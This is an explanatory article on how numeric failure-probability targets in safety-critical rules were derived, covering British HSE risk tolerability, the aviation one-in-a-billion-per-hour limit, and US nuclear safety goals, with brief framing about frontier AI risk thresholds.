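# How numeric failure-probability targets in safety-critical specifications were derived

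## What a failure-probability target is and how one is built

A failure-probability target is the highest probability or rate of a stated failure that a rule or specification allows. Engineers work to such targets in aircraft, nuclear reactors, chemical plants, railway signalling, cars and spacecraft. The best known is probably aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Each target came from a short calculation in which somebody took a starting figure, made several choices about it and then divided, although people often quote the results as if they were measurements. A comparable target for general-purpose AI (models that do many kinds of task for many users, such as large language models) depends on whether anyone can do the same calculation for a technology with no long accident record and no obvious unit of use.

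The demand for published numbers is fairly recent. In Britain it came from Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1986 he recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk, because he believed public opinion should underlie the judgment. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), a revision of a 1988 text. In it, HSE recalls that many experts thought such figures too uncertain for the public to grasp, and that others expected open discussion would only provoke objections.

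Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung also argue, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), that fixing a numeric limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. They concede that the limit also gives the company a motive to produce low estimates.

### What the number covers and what it omits

A complete target names an event, a period or situation in which the event might happen, and a probability. Product-safety standards add severity. The international guide ISO/IEC Guide 51, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes as its basis, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Most targets express severity only in the definition of the event, such as "catastrophic" or "death of one person".

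The number leaves out the benefits of the activity, who enjoys them, and any causes of failure that nobody modelled. It also counts a worker killed by an explosion today the same as one who dies of a radiation-induced cancer thirty years from now, a simplification that HSE adopts for the sake of comparison and admits is a bias. In 1988 HSE calculated the yearly chance of a large uncontrolled release from a modern reactor at about 1 in a million, then widened the estimate to between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 to allow for what it could not quantify. It warned readers against taking "1 in a million" literally. The figure means roughly that the chance is a hundred times smaller than one people can judge from experience, such as the chance of dying on the road this year.

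### Units

Engineers count failures per hour, per year, per demand (each time a safety device has to act) or per mission. For example, a hypothetical part that fails at random might average one failure per million hours.

| Unit | What one has to assume | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per hour | Nothing further | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Per mission | A mission lasts 10 hours | 1 in 100,000 |
| Per year | The part runs all 8,760 hours | about 1 in 114 |
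| Per demand | The part waits on standby and gets a test once a year, so a hidden fault lasts half a year on average | about 1 in 228 |

The figures all describe the same part, but the largest is nearly 9,000 times the smallest. (The exact probability of at least one failure is 1 − e^(−rate × time), but rate × time approximates this well when the product is small.) Every conversion requires information about how the part is used that the original figure does not include.

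Published statistics show how easily this misleads. An appendix to HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) lists the risk of injury as 1 in 2,326,000 per fairground ride, 1 in 1,432,000 per kilometre by road and 1 in 1,533,000 per rail journey. These figures look similar, but someone who takes ten rides, travels 10,000 kilometres by road and makes 450 train journeys in a year has a yearly chance of injury of about 1 in 233,000 at the fair, 1 in 143 on the road and 1 in 3,400 on the train. In the other direction, the consultancy Risktec calculated from HSE's data that 116 hang-gliding flights or 320 rock climbs in a year carry a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, which is about 1 in 116,000 per flight.

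The choice of people in the denominator matters as much as the choice of hours. HSE notes that averaging the risk of hang-gliding over a whole nation would be meaningless, because most people never do it. Michael Barnes, who ran the inquiry into a new reactor at Hinkley Point, suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year on the average risk to a plant's workers. HSE declined to make it a standard because the average depends on whether one counts temporary staff, contractors and people who never go near radiation.

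### Individual and societal risk

Individual risk is the yearly probability that the activity kills one particular person. In practice, analysts calculate it for a hypothetical person in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as a child who is always in the house nearest the site. Societal risk is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill a given number of people or more.

Individual risk can stay the same while the number of people an accident would kill grows. If a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that kills everyone living within reach, each resident bears an individual risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, whether ten people live there or a thousand. With a thousand residents, however, the explosion would be a national disaster.

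Analysts show societal risk with an FN-curve, which plots the frequency F of accidents with at least N deaths against N, using logarithmic scales for both. The curve can come from models or from accident records. HSE's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves* used British data from 1967 to 2001 to compare railway accidents with road and air accidents. A regulator can then draw a criterion line on the diagram and ask that the curve stay below it. If the line has a slope of −1, the maximum allowed frequency falls tenfold for each tenfold increase in N.

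In 2001 HSE fixed one point for such a line by treating an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. With a slope of −1, the corresponding frequency for 500 deaths is 1 in 50,000 a year. The point comes from a study of the chemical and oil installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk, after improvements, ministers judged just tolerable. In 1992 HSE gave that improved risk as about 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident with more than 1,500 casualties. Casualties include the injured, so the two statements need not conflict, but the 2001 criterion kept the frequency and not the size of the accident.

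Criterion lines also have a logical defect, which Andrew Evans and N. Verlander pointed out in 1997: the verdict depends on where the boundary of the system is drawn. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example using the line F = 1/N, where F is the yearly frequency of accidents killing N or more people. One system has an accident killing 10 people with frequency 0.1 a year, and another has an accident killing 100 with frequency 0.01. Both touch the line, so both are just tolerable. If they are combined and allowed twice the limit, 2/N, their curve reaches at most 55 percent of it, and the pair is comfortably tolerable. If the pair is held to the original line instead, it fails, because accidents killing 10 or more people now occur 0.11 times a year and the line permits only 0.1. Evans and Verlander preferred to minimise the average harm.

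### The derivation in four steps

Most derivations, however different their vocabulary, follow one pattern. Somebody chooses an anchor, meaning a starting number such as a past accident rate or a background death rate. They decide what fraction of it is tolerable. They apportion the result, giving each cause or system a share. Then they divide by exposure, the quantity against which the rate is counted. As a formula:

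**target = (tolerable yearly risk × share given to this cause) ÷ (yearly exposure × chance that the failure leads to the harm)**

Suppose a regulator wants a target for an invented factory press, and the failure in question is a control fault that closes the press unexpectedly. Workers in such factories die in accidents at a rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, which serves as the anchor. (The British average for employees in the late 1990s was close to this, at 1 in 125,000.) The regulator decides that the press may add a tenth of that, or 1 in a million. Engineers list five ways in which the press could kill and give each an equal share, so control faults get 1 in 5 million. An operator spends 1,000 hours a year at the press, and an unexpected closure kills the operator one time in fifty. The target is therefore

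(0.000001 × 0.2) ÷ (1,000 × 0.02) = 0.00000001 per hour,

or one such fault in 100 million hours.

The death rate and the working hours are facts that can be looked up, but the one-in-fifty is an estimate, the equal split is a convention, and the tenth is a value judgment for which no measurement exists. If each of these last three could reasonably have been three times higher or lower, the answer could lie anywhere from about 1 in 4 million hours to 1 in 2.7 billion. The list of causes must also be complete, because a sixth cause of death would have no share of the tolerable total and would add to it.

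This target limits the risk to an individual and does not depend on the number of presses. If each press runs 2,000 hours a year with an operator always present, the target permits one death in 250 years for 10,000 presses and four deaths a year for ten million. A regulator who wants to limit total deaths has to start from a tolerable number across the whole fleet and divide it by the fleet's hours, so the target becomes stricter as sales grow.

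When accidents are rare, an anchor based on accident records can depend heavily on the period chosen. Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, used 53 years of records to estimate a mean rate of 0.17 fatal collisions, derailments and overruns a year in 2019. The last twelve of those years had none, so counting only those years would have given an anchor of zero. In Norway, Elvik found two major train accidents between 1962 and 2011, so whether any ten-year window contains one is largely luck.

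### Choosing the tolerable level

HSE uses "tolerable" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech. Tolerating a risk means living with it for some benefit while keeping it under review and reducing it where possible, whereas accepting a risk means taking it pretty much as it stands. People have tried to determine the tolerable level from past behaviour, comparison with other risks, and the balance of cost and benefit.

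The appeal to past behaviour goes back to Chauncey Starr's 1969 paper *Social benefit versus technological risk*. Starr assumed that society has already reached acceptable balances between the benefits of technology and accidental deaths through trial, error and correction, so accident statistics reveal what people will put up with. Otway and Cohen note in *Revealed Preferences* that the alternative is to ask people in surveys. Methodologists and laymen alike seem to see the word "acceptable" as the weak point of Starr's method, because people may have endured a risk that they did not know of or could not refuse.

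HSE arrived at its own figures by comparing risks. In 1992 it judged that a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any substantial group of workers in British industry ordinarily accepted, with only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots above it. HSE made that the limit for workers and divided it by ten for members of the public, giving 1 in 10,000, which it noted happened to match the risk of dying in traffic. The factor of ten reflects a judgment that people who have not chosen a risk deserve much more protection, and HSE's argument does not derive the number itself. HSE set the lower level at 1 in a million, roughly the risk of electrocution at home, as a risk that does not change anyone's behaviour.

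A risk of 1 in a million a year is a larger share of some people's risk of death than of others'. HSE compares it with a background risk of about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, of which it is a ten-thousandth. For girls aged 5 to 14, whose yearly risk of death was 1 in 8,696, it is nearly one percent. The limit for workers is so loose that it rarely matters. In construction, for example, the death rate in 1999/2000 was 1 in 21,438.

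Weighing the cost of a safety measure against its benefit requires a monetary value for preventing a death. In 2001 HSE set this at about £1 million, which means that an average person would pay £10 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Suppose a guard costs £15,000 and, for ten years, halves the risk of death for twenty workers who each face a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. It prevents 0.01 deaths, worth £10,000 before any discounting, so on a simple comparison of cost and benefit it is not worth buying.

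British law requires whoever creates a risk to keep reducing it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth, not just more. This principle is known as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The test comes from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, and would very likely require the factory to buy the £15,000 guard, but not one costing £1 million. HSE sets no fixed ratio for "grossly" and expects proportionately more spending the closer a risk is to the upper limit. ALARP applies between that limit, above which HSE would ordinarily rule an activity out, and the 1 in a million level, below which it would not usually press for further reduction.

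*Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a review for the American nuclear regulator, found that precedent, formal analysis and expert judgment all depend on value judgments. Its main argument is that accepting a risk means choosing it over some alternative, so no single number can express acceptable risk for a whole society. HSE's practice is consistent with this. It advises against most new housing near a chemical plant where the individual risk exceeds 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times stricter than its general limit for the public, partly because refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs little.

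### Limit, target or aid to judgment

How strictly a number binds depends on whether it is a legal limit, a design target, or an aid to judgment. An operator who exceeds a legal limit breaks the law, whatever it would have cost to comply. Engineers aim for a design target in new products, but older equipment that misses it may stay in service. An aid to judgment is one of several considerations in a decision. Koessler and colleagues similarly distinguish thresholds that determine a decision from thresholds that only inform it, and they recommend using AI thresholds only to inform decisions until risk estimates improve.

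After the Hinkley Point inquiry, HSE had two figures for the same risk to the public. The most it would tolerate from any large plant was 1 in 10,000 a year, and its benchmark for new nuclear stations was 1 in 100,000 a year. By 2001 HSE was describing its tolerability figures as guidelines to be used with common sense. Other British rules of the time set strict numerical limits that employers could not lawfully exceed, such as those on the concentration of certain dangerous substances in workplace air. An inspector can measure those concentrations with an instrument, but a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year can only be calculated.

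## Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour

United States law requires the maker of a large passenger aircraft to show that each catastrophic failure condition is "extremely improbable". A failure condition is an effect that one or more failures have on the aircraft and its occupants, such as the loss of all pitch control. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The law gives no number, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, defines "extremely improbable" in an advisory circular as an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per flight hour. The circular is guidance, and manufacturers may use another method to show that they comply with the law.

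### From one accident per million hours to 10⁻⁹

An appendix to the current circular, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), traces the number to Concorde. In the 1960s the British regulators who wrote a safety standard for the supersonic airliner took the probability of a severe accident to be about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶. They roughly estimated that hazards from the aircraft's systems, such as its controls, hydraulics and electrics, accounted for 10 percent of those accidents. They wanted a new aircraft to do no worse, so all its system failures together could cause at most one severe accident in 10 million hours:

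10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

The Concorde standard stopped at this total. During certification the regulators found that checking it was onerous, because nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets a total until they have analysed every system on board. They therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

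This limit went into the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements, and the FAA adopted it in the first edition of its circular *System Design Analysis* (1982).

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Severe accidents from all causes | 1 per million hours | Measured, then rounded to a power of ten |
| Tolerable fraction of that rate | All of it | Value judgment that new aircraft should be no worse than old ones |
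| Share due to systems | 10 percent | Rough estimate |
| Catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft | 100 | Assumption |
| Division among them | Equal | Convention |

The derivation follows the general four-step pattern, with two simplifications. The anchor is already a rate per hour, so it doesn't need to be divided by exposure. The chance that the failure leads to the harm is 1, because a catastrophic condition is defined as one that kills people.

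The assumption of a hundred conditions is the weakest input. A 2002 draft rule, which an advisory committee prepared under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis Harmonization and Technology Update* (1996), calls it "somewhat arbitrary". Daniels (2024), in the system-safety mailing list thread *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, points out that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the same account in its guidance and uses the word "arbitrarily". The FAA's history cites no count from an actual aircraft. In the same thread, the safety researcher Phil Koopman recalled the number as perhaps ten but warned that he might be wrong.

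The 2002 draft also lists two assumptions that the British apparently left unstated. One is that only catastrophic failure conditions contribute much to the probability of a catastrophe, as long as the rules also limit the less severe conditions. The other is that engineers can foresee every contributing condition.

| Change to one input | Resulting limit per condition |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1 billion hours |
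| The accident record is three times better | 1 in 3 billion hours |
| Systems cause 30 percent of accidents | 1 in 330 million hours |
| An aircraft has 10 catastrophic conditions | 1 in 100 million hours |
| An aircraft has 1,000 catastrophic conditions | 1 in 10 billion hours |
| New aircraft must be ten times safer than old ones | 1 in 10 billion hours |

If the accident rate, the systems' share of accidents and the number of failure conditions could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the limit could be anywhere between 1 in 37 million and 1 in 27 billion per flight hour. At best, the inputs are precise enough to set the limit to the nearest power of ten.

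### The same calculation with recent accident figures

Flying has become much safer since the 1960s. Large Western-built jets had 129 fatal accidents between 1990 and 2002, or about ten a year, according to EUROCONTROL's *Examples of Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, a draft method from Europe's air traffic organisation. In 2024 the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million commercial flights, including those by propeller aircraft. If the average flight lasts two hours, that is one fatal accident per 11.6 million hours, against the one severe accident per million hours that the British started from. ("Severe" and "fatal" are not quite the same, but the gap is too wide for the definitions to explain.)

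Using the 2024 rate and leaving everything else unchanged, the limit would be about 1 in 12 billion hours. The association counted only one fatal accident in 2023, so using that year's rate instead would give a limit more than six times stricter than the 2024 figure.

The original allowance for all system failures together, one accident in 10 million hours, is now slightly more than the fatal accident rate from all causes. If aircraft systems failed as often as this allowance permits, the number of fatal accidents would roughly double. The FAA has nevertheless kept the Concorde values because it still considers the safety that aircraft achieve in service under this guidance acceptable. The justification for the limit is therefore now the service record of the aircraft certified under it, rather than the original derivation. Those aircraft also had to meet many other requirements, so it is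 impossible to tell from their record how much of their safety is due to the limit.

### The severity ladder

The more severe a failure condition is, the lower its permitted probability, so catastrophic conditions have the strictest limit. The last column of this table applies each limit to a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours in their lives, or 60 million hours in all.

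| Class | Typical effect | Term for the permitted probability | Limit per flight hour | Expected events at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | Probable | 10⁻³ | 60 per aircraft |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ | 0.6 per aircraft |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to be relied upon, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the pilots | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ | 6 in the whole fleet |
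| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ | 0.06 in the whole fleet |

Failures with no effect on safety have no probability limit. The figure for minor failure conditions is only a reference, and the FAA does not require a calculation for it.

The FAA also defines each term in words, and for a fleet of this size the definitions agree well with the numbers. The FAA does not expect a remote condition to occur on every aircraft, but it may occur several times across a number of them. An extremely remote condition may occur a few times in the life of all aircraft of the type.

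The severity categories have changed more than the probability figures. In 1982 the FAA sorted functions into non-essential, essential and critical, and described the probability ranges as overlapping goals because probability estimates are inexact. The next edition, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), classified failure conditions as minor, major or catastrophic. "Major" then covered everything between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, a ten-thousandfold range, and a manufacturer had to agree with the FAA on where in that range a particular condition belonged. European regulators had kept the British "hazardous" class, which divides that range in two, and the FAA added it in 2024.

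The FAA also allows some leeway, because component failure rates are seldom known precisely. It accepts a calculated value up to three times the limit, and sometimes higher, as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, so a result of 1 in 330 million hours can pass.

### What counts as an hour

Because the limit is set per flight hour, a system that is dangerous for only part of a flight can meet it on long flights but exceed it on short ones. MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability* gives the example of a system that can cause a catastrophe only in the first 30 minutes, at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 10⁻⁸ per flight. On an aircraft whose flights average ten hours, the probability is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which just meets the limit. On an aircraft that makes two-hour flights, it is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, five times the limit, although the risk per flight is the same.

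For such a risk, the FAA now asks manufacturers to divide the probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight lasts, instead of averaging it over the whole flight. The system in the example then has a probability of 10⁻⁸ per flight hour on both aircraft, which is ten times the limit.

### "Not in the life of all aircraft of one type"

The verbal definition of "extremely improbable" offers a second way to arrive at the number. In 1988 the FAA described such conditions as so unlikely that nobody expects them during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. The hypothetical fleet above passes this test for any single condition:

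1,000 aircraft × 60,000 hours × 10⁻⁹ = 0.06 events,

or about a 6 percent chance that the condition ever occurs. But if the aircraft has a hundred catastrophic conditions and all of them sit at the limit, the expected number of events is 6, and the chance of at least one is above 99 percent. Each condition on its own is not expected to occur, yet some catastrophe is almost certain.

When the British number was new, fleets were too small for the difference to show. Ladkin (2024), in the same mailing-list thread, quotes a check from E. Lloyd and W. Tye's 1982 book *Systematic Safety*. They assumed 100 conditions, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. Such a fleet would fly 300,000 hours and have 0.03 catastrophes a year, or one about every 33 years, which they considered close to "virtually never". Ladkin notes that fleets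 are now much larger and counts 1,115 Boeing 787s in service. With Lloyd and Tye's other assumptions, a fleet of that size would have a catastrophe about every three years.

The limit per hour does not tighten as more aircraft fly, and the FAA applies it to each aircraft type separately. According to the 2002 draft, the term was originally meant to describe something not anticipated on any large passenger aircraft, but in practice the FAA can only judge the design under review. The draft argues that safety assessments are conservative enough to more than offset the accumulation of risk across types. This is plausible given the accident record, but the derivation contains no such margin.

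EUROCONTROL's method treats traffic growth differently. It sorts accidents from the same kind of record by type and phase of flight, projects traffic to a chosen year, and sets the permitted rate so that the number of accidents does not rise. The method needs many accidents, but some of its categories have none. The 129 accidents included 34 in which a crew flew a controllable aircraft into the ground, but only three involvements in mid-air collisions and no fatal collision on a taxiway. For the empty categories, EUROCONTROL has to estimate the rate in other ways, such as from incidents that could have led to an accident.

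### Why the FAA denies that these are accident-rate goals

The FAA states that these probability values do not represent its accident-rate goals or expectations. It intends them only for use alongside engineering judgment in weighing hazards that can be treated statistically. A manufacturer that calculates a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour has not complied with the rule if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

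This position is reasonable because the calculation leaves out much of what causes accidents. It assigns no probability to crew errors or software mistakes. It also excludes some physical failures, for example engine rotors that burst through their casing and certain flight control jams, which the rule exempts and other regulations address through design requirements. For emergency exits and lighting, the FAA found that evacuations vary too much to determine a probability.

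The limit was derived from an accident rate. According to the 2002 draft, the main purpose of the British guidelines was to ensure that adding more critical systems to aircraft would not make serious accidents more likely. The FAA now uses the resulting figure as a guide for judging each failure condition separately and makes no claim about their combined probability. This avoids having to add up a hundred conditions, but it also means that nobody has to check the derivation's assumption that there are only a hundred.

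### Why no single failure may be catastrophic

The rule also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure is. This requirement is older than the numeric limit and takes precedence over it. Designers must assume that any single component or connection will fail during any flight, and the aircraft must survive the failure.

Nobody could verify a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single part, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. In 1988 the FAA wrote that service experience without a given failure "may be extensive, but it can never be enough". With two independent parts, engineers can work from failure rates they can observe. Suppose that either of two parts can do a job, that each fails once in 100,000 hours, and that mechanics confirm both are working before every ten-hour flight. The chance that a particular part fails during the flight is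 10⁻⁴, and the chance that both do is 10⁻⁸. Dividing by ten hours gives 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The multiplication is valid only if the parts fail independently. If one in a thousand of those failures had a common cause, such as a fire or a leak that disabled both parts, this alone would contribute 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the limit. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. As a result, much of the work in a safety assessment is looking for shared power supplies, shared sensors, and pipes and cables that run too close together.

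Hidden failures also weaken the protection, because a backup that has failed unnoticed can't take over when it is needed. Where two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, the FAA limits the probability of each. If the hidden failure is present 1 time in 1,000, the other may occur at most about once in a million hours, which again multiplies to 10⁻⁹ per hour.

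The FAA allows a narrow exception to the ban on single failures. A manufacturer may disregard a failure if any knowledgeable and experienced person would conclude that it simply would not occur. The manufacturer may not use calculated probabilities to argue this.

### Small aircraft

The FAA used the same recipe for small aircraft and got a much looser limit. For light single-engine aircraft it started from about one fatal accident per 10,000 hours of flight in poor visibility, a hundred times worse than the airliners' anchor. It again attributed 10 percent to systems, but assumed only ten catastrophic conditions, because the aircraft are simpler:

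10⁻⁴ × 0.1 ÷ 10 = 10⁻⁶ per flight hour.

The FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011) divides small aircraft into four classes, and the probability that counts as "extremely improbable" depends on the class. The limit for a catastrophic condition is 10⁻⁶ per flight hour for the lightest aircraft, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ for the next two classes, and 10⁻⁹ for commuter aircraft. The limit for the lightest class is a thousand times more lenient than the limit for airliners. A factor of 100 comes from the worse accident record of these aircraft and a factor of 10 from their shorter list of catastrophic conditions.

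Basing a limit on past accident rates has a perverse effect, since the more dangerous a type of flying has been, the more failures its new equipment may have. The FAA accepted this because it wanted more safety equipment in small aircraft, and it introduced the classes in *Equipment, Systems, and Installations in Part 23 Airplanes* (1999) for that purpose. Most accidents in private flying result from pilots' decisions, often because the pilot has lost track of the terrain or the weather. Moving maps and terrain warnings help with that, but few owners of light aircraft could afford them if they had to meet an airliner's reliability requirements. A display that fails more often than an airliner's can still prevent more accidents than it causes. By 2011 the FAA had found, from a demonstration programme in Alaska, that the classes had brought a significant safety benefit and lower accident rates.

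### Air taxis

EASA had no accident record to start from when it wrote rules for electric air taxis. Its *SC-VTOL-01 Comment Response Document* describes them as a new category of aircraft that carry people and take off and land vertically on powered lift. Although many are no bigger than a light aircraft, EASA made the limit depend on use instead of adopting the light-aircraft limits. Under its *Easy Access Rules for small category VCA* (2024), an air taxi that carries paying passengers or flies over congested areas must meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ for each catastrophic condition, the same as an airliner, and no single failure may be catastrophic. The agency allows looser limits for small aircraft in other uses.

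In one respect this is stricter than the European rule for large helicopters, which requires catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable but does not expressly forbid single failures that are catastrophic. EASA decided how much protection passengers and people on the ground deserve and took the number from airliners. A regulator can do this for any new technology, but the original calculation cannot yet be repeated for air taxis, because nobody knows how often they crash, what share of the crashes their systems will cause or how many catastrophic failure conditions they have.

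### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led an automatic function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS was meant to act when the nose was too high relative to the airflow, and it relied on one sensor at a time to measure this angle.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, reported in 2019 that Boeing had classified unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure condition. The limit for a major condition is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and the ban on single failures does not apply, so a design with one sensor was allowed. If Boeing had classified the condition as catastrophic, the limit would have been 10,000 times stricter, and the ban would have ruled out a single sensor whatever its failure rate.

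The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that the pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and counter it with the trim controls. Boeing tested this in a simulator by introducing only the movement. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, and the crews had to work out what was wrong while dealing with all of these.

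If a failure occurs at 10⁻⁵ per hour and causes a crash only when the crew doesn't respond correctly, the crew can fail at most 1 time in 10,000 for crashes to stay within 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the crew fails 1 time in 100, crashes occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the limit. Boeing assumed that the crew would respond correctly and did not have to estimate the probability that they wouldn't. The FAA has held since at least 1988 that quantifying crew error is not feasible. It lets manufacturers take full credit for a corrective action if pilots can reasonably be expected to perform it, which amounts to assuming in the calculation that they never fail.

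In 2020 Congress instructed the FAA to have manufacturers document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly, and the FAA revised its circular. Manufacturers should now verify that pilots will recognise a warning, consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, and change the task or the system if the crew cannot be expected to manage. The FAA still holds that nobody can usefully calculate the probability of crew error, so a yes-or-no judgment about the pilots can still move a failure condition to a different severity category.

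## Nuclear power's safety goals and core damage limits

American limits on reactor accidents start from the everyday risk of dying, not from the industry's own accidents. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, wrote its safety goals in the early 1980s, reactors had no record of fatal accidents like that of airliners, so it could not simply ask new plants to be no worse than old ones. Instead, it asked that a reactor add at most 0.1 percent to the risks its neighbours already faced. The better-known limit of one severely damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years has a different origin. (A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.)

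### From Farmer's curve to Three Mile Island

Early regulators imagined a few very bad accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about each, and checked that the containment building and the distance from towns would protect the public. They did not calculate probabilities. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed judging accidents by their frequency as well as their consequences. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history of the American goals, notes that Farmer measured the consequences in curies of iodine-131, a radioactive substance that collects in the thyroid.

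Farmer drew a line on a log-log plot of accident frequency against release size and accepted any accident below it. The line had a slope of −1.5, so a release ten times larger had to be about 32 times rarer. If such a line permits a release of 1,000 curies once in 1,000 reactor-years, it permits 10,000 curies once in about 32,000 and 100,000 curies once in a million. Like aviation's limit for each failure condition, the line applies to each accident separately and does not cap their total, so an analyst who splits one accident into ten slightly different ones gets ten times the allowance.

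The first American proposals used a single number for accidents of very different severity. In 1973 the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. They defined a serious accident as one that caused a radiation dose above the limits in the reactor siting rules, such as 25 rem to the whole body, which is too little to make a person ill immediately. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, proposed the same frequency for an accident as bad as the crash of a mid-sized jet.

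The *Reactor Safety Study*, which the government published in 1975, provided the first method for checking a reactor against such figures. It started from events such as a broken pipe, traced what would happen if each safety system worked or failed, and multiplied the probabilities along each path. For example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, that path leads to a melted core once in 100,000 years. By adding up all the paths, the study estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. A review panel found in 1978 that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty of its estimates, and the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

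Two months later, in March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Both official inquiries recommended that the NRC state more clearly what level of safety it was aiming for.

### The advisory committee's trial goals

The advisory committee produced the first full set of goals in October 1980. It gave most of them as a pair of numbers, an upper limit that no plant should exceed and a lower level to aim for. It based the pair for total deaths on estimates that pollution from a coal-fired plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what one large plant generates in a year. The committee took the bottom of that range, 10 deaths, as the upper limit for delayed cancer deaths from a nuclear plant, and set the goal at fewer than two.

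The committee made the limits for early deaths, which follow soon after an accident, five times stricter than the limits for cancers that develop years later. It also gave large accidents extra weight by raising the number of early deaths to the power 1.2, so 1,000 early deaths in one accident count as about 4,000. The committee wanted to encourage designers to reduce the potential for catastrophe, but the history contains no calculation behind either the 1.2 or the factor of five.

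### Adding 0.1 percent to everyday risk

The NRC's own proposal followed in February 1982. It dropped the extra weight for large accidents and replaced the numbers based on coal with a percentage of existing risks. After a revision in 1983 and a two-year trial, the final policy statement of August 1986 kept two numeric objectives:

- For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
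- For people in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

The percentages turn into yearly probabilities as follows, with American figures for 1980 as the anchor.

| Step | Prompt death | Cancer death |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 227 million people | about 106,000 in accidents | about 417,000 |
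| Background risk per person per year | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻³ |
| Rounded | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Tolerable addition | 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Resulting limit per person per year | 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 1 in 2 million | 2 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 500,000 |
| People over whom the NRC averages the risk | Those within 1 mile of the site boundary | Those within 10 miles of the site |

The 0.1 percent is a value judgment applied to factual background risks. The NRC justified it by saying that so small an addition supports the expectation that people who live or work near a plant "would have no special concern due to the plant's proximity". It also said that a larger addition would not necessarily be significant. The policy statement cites no survey to support its claim about how people would feel, and it gives no argument that rules out 1 percent or 0.01 percent.

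A limit tied to the accident death rate can also change for reasons unrelated to reactors. In 2023 about 223,000 Americans died in accidents, largely because drug overdoses had become so common. The same calculation would now allow a reactor to cause about 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ prompt deaths per person per year, a third more than before, even if neither reactors nor their neighbours' willingness to bear the risk had changed. In practice the NRC still uses 5 × 10⁻⁷.

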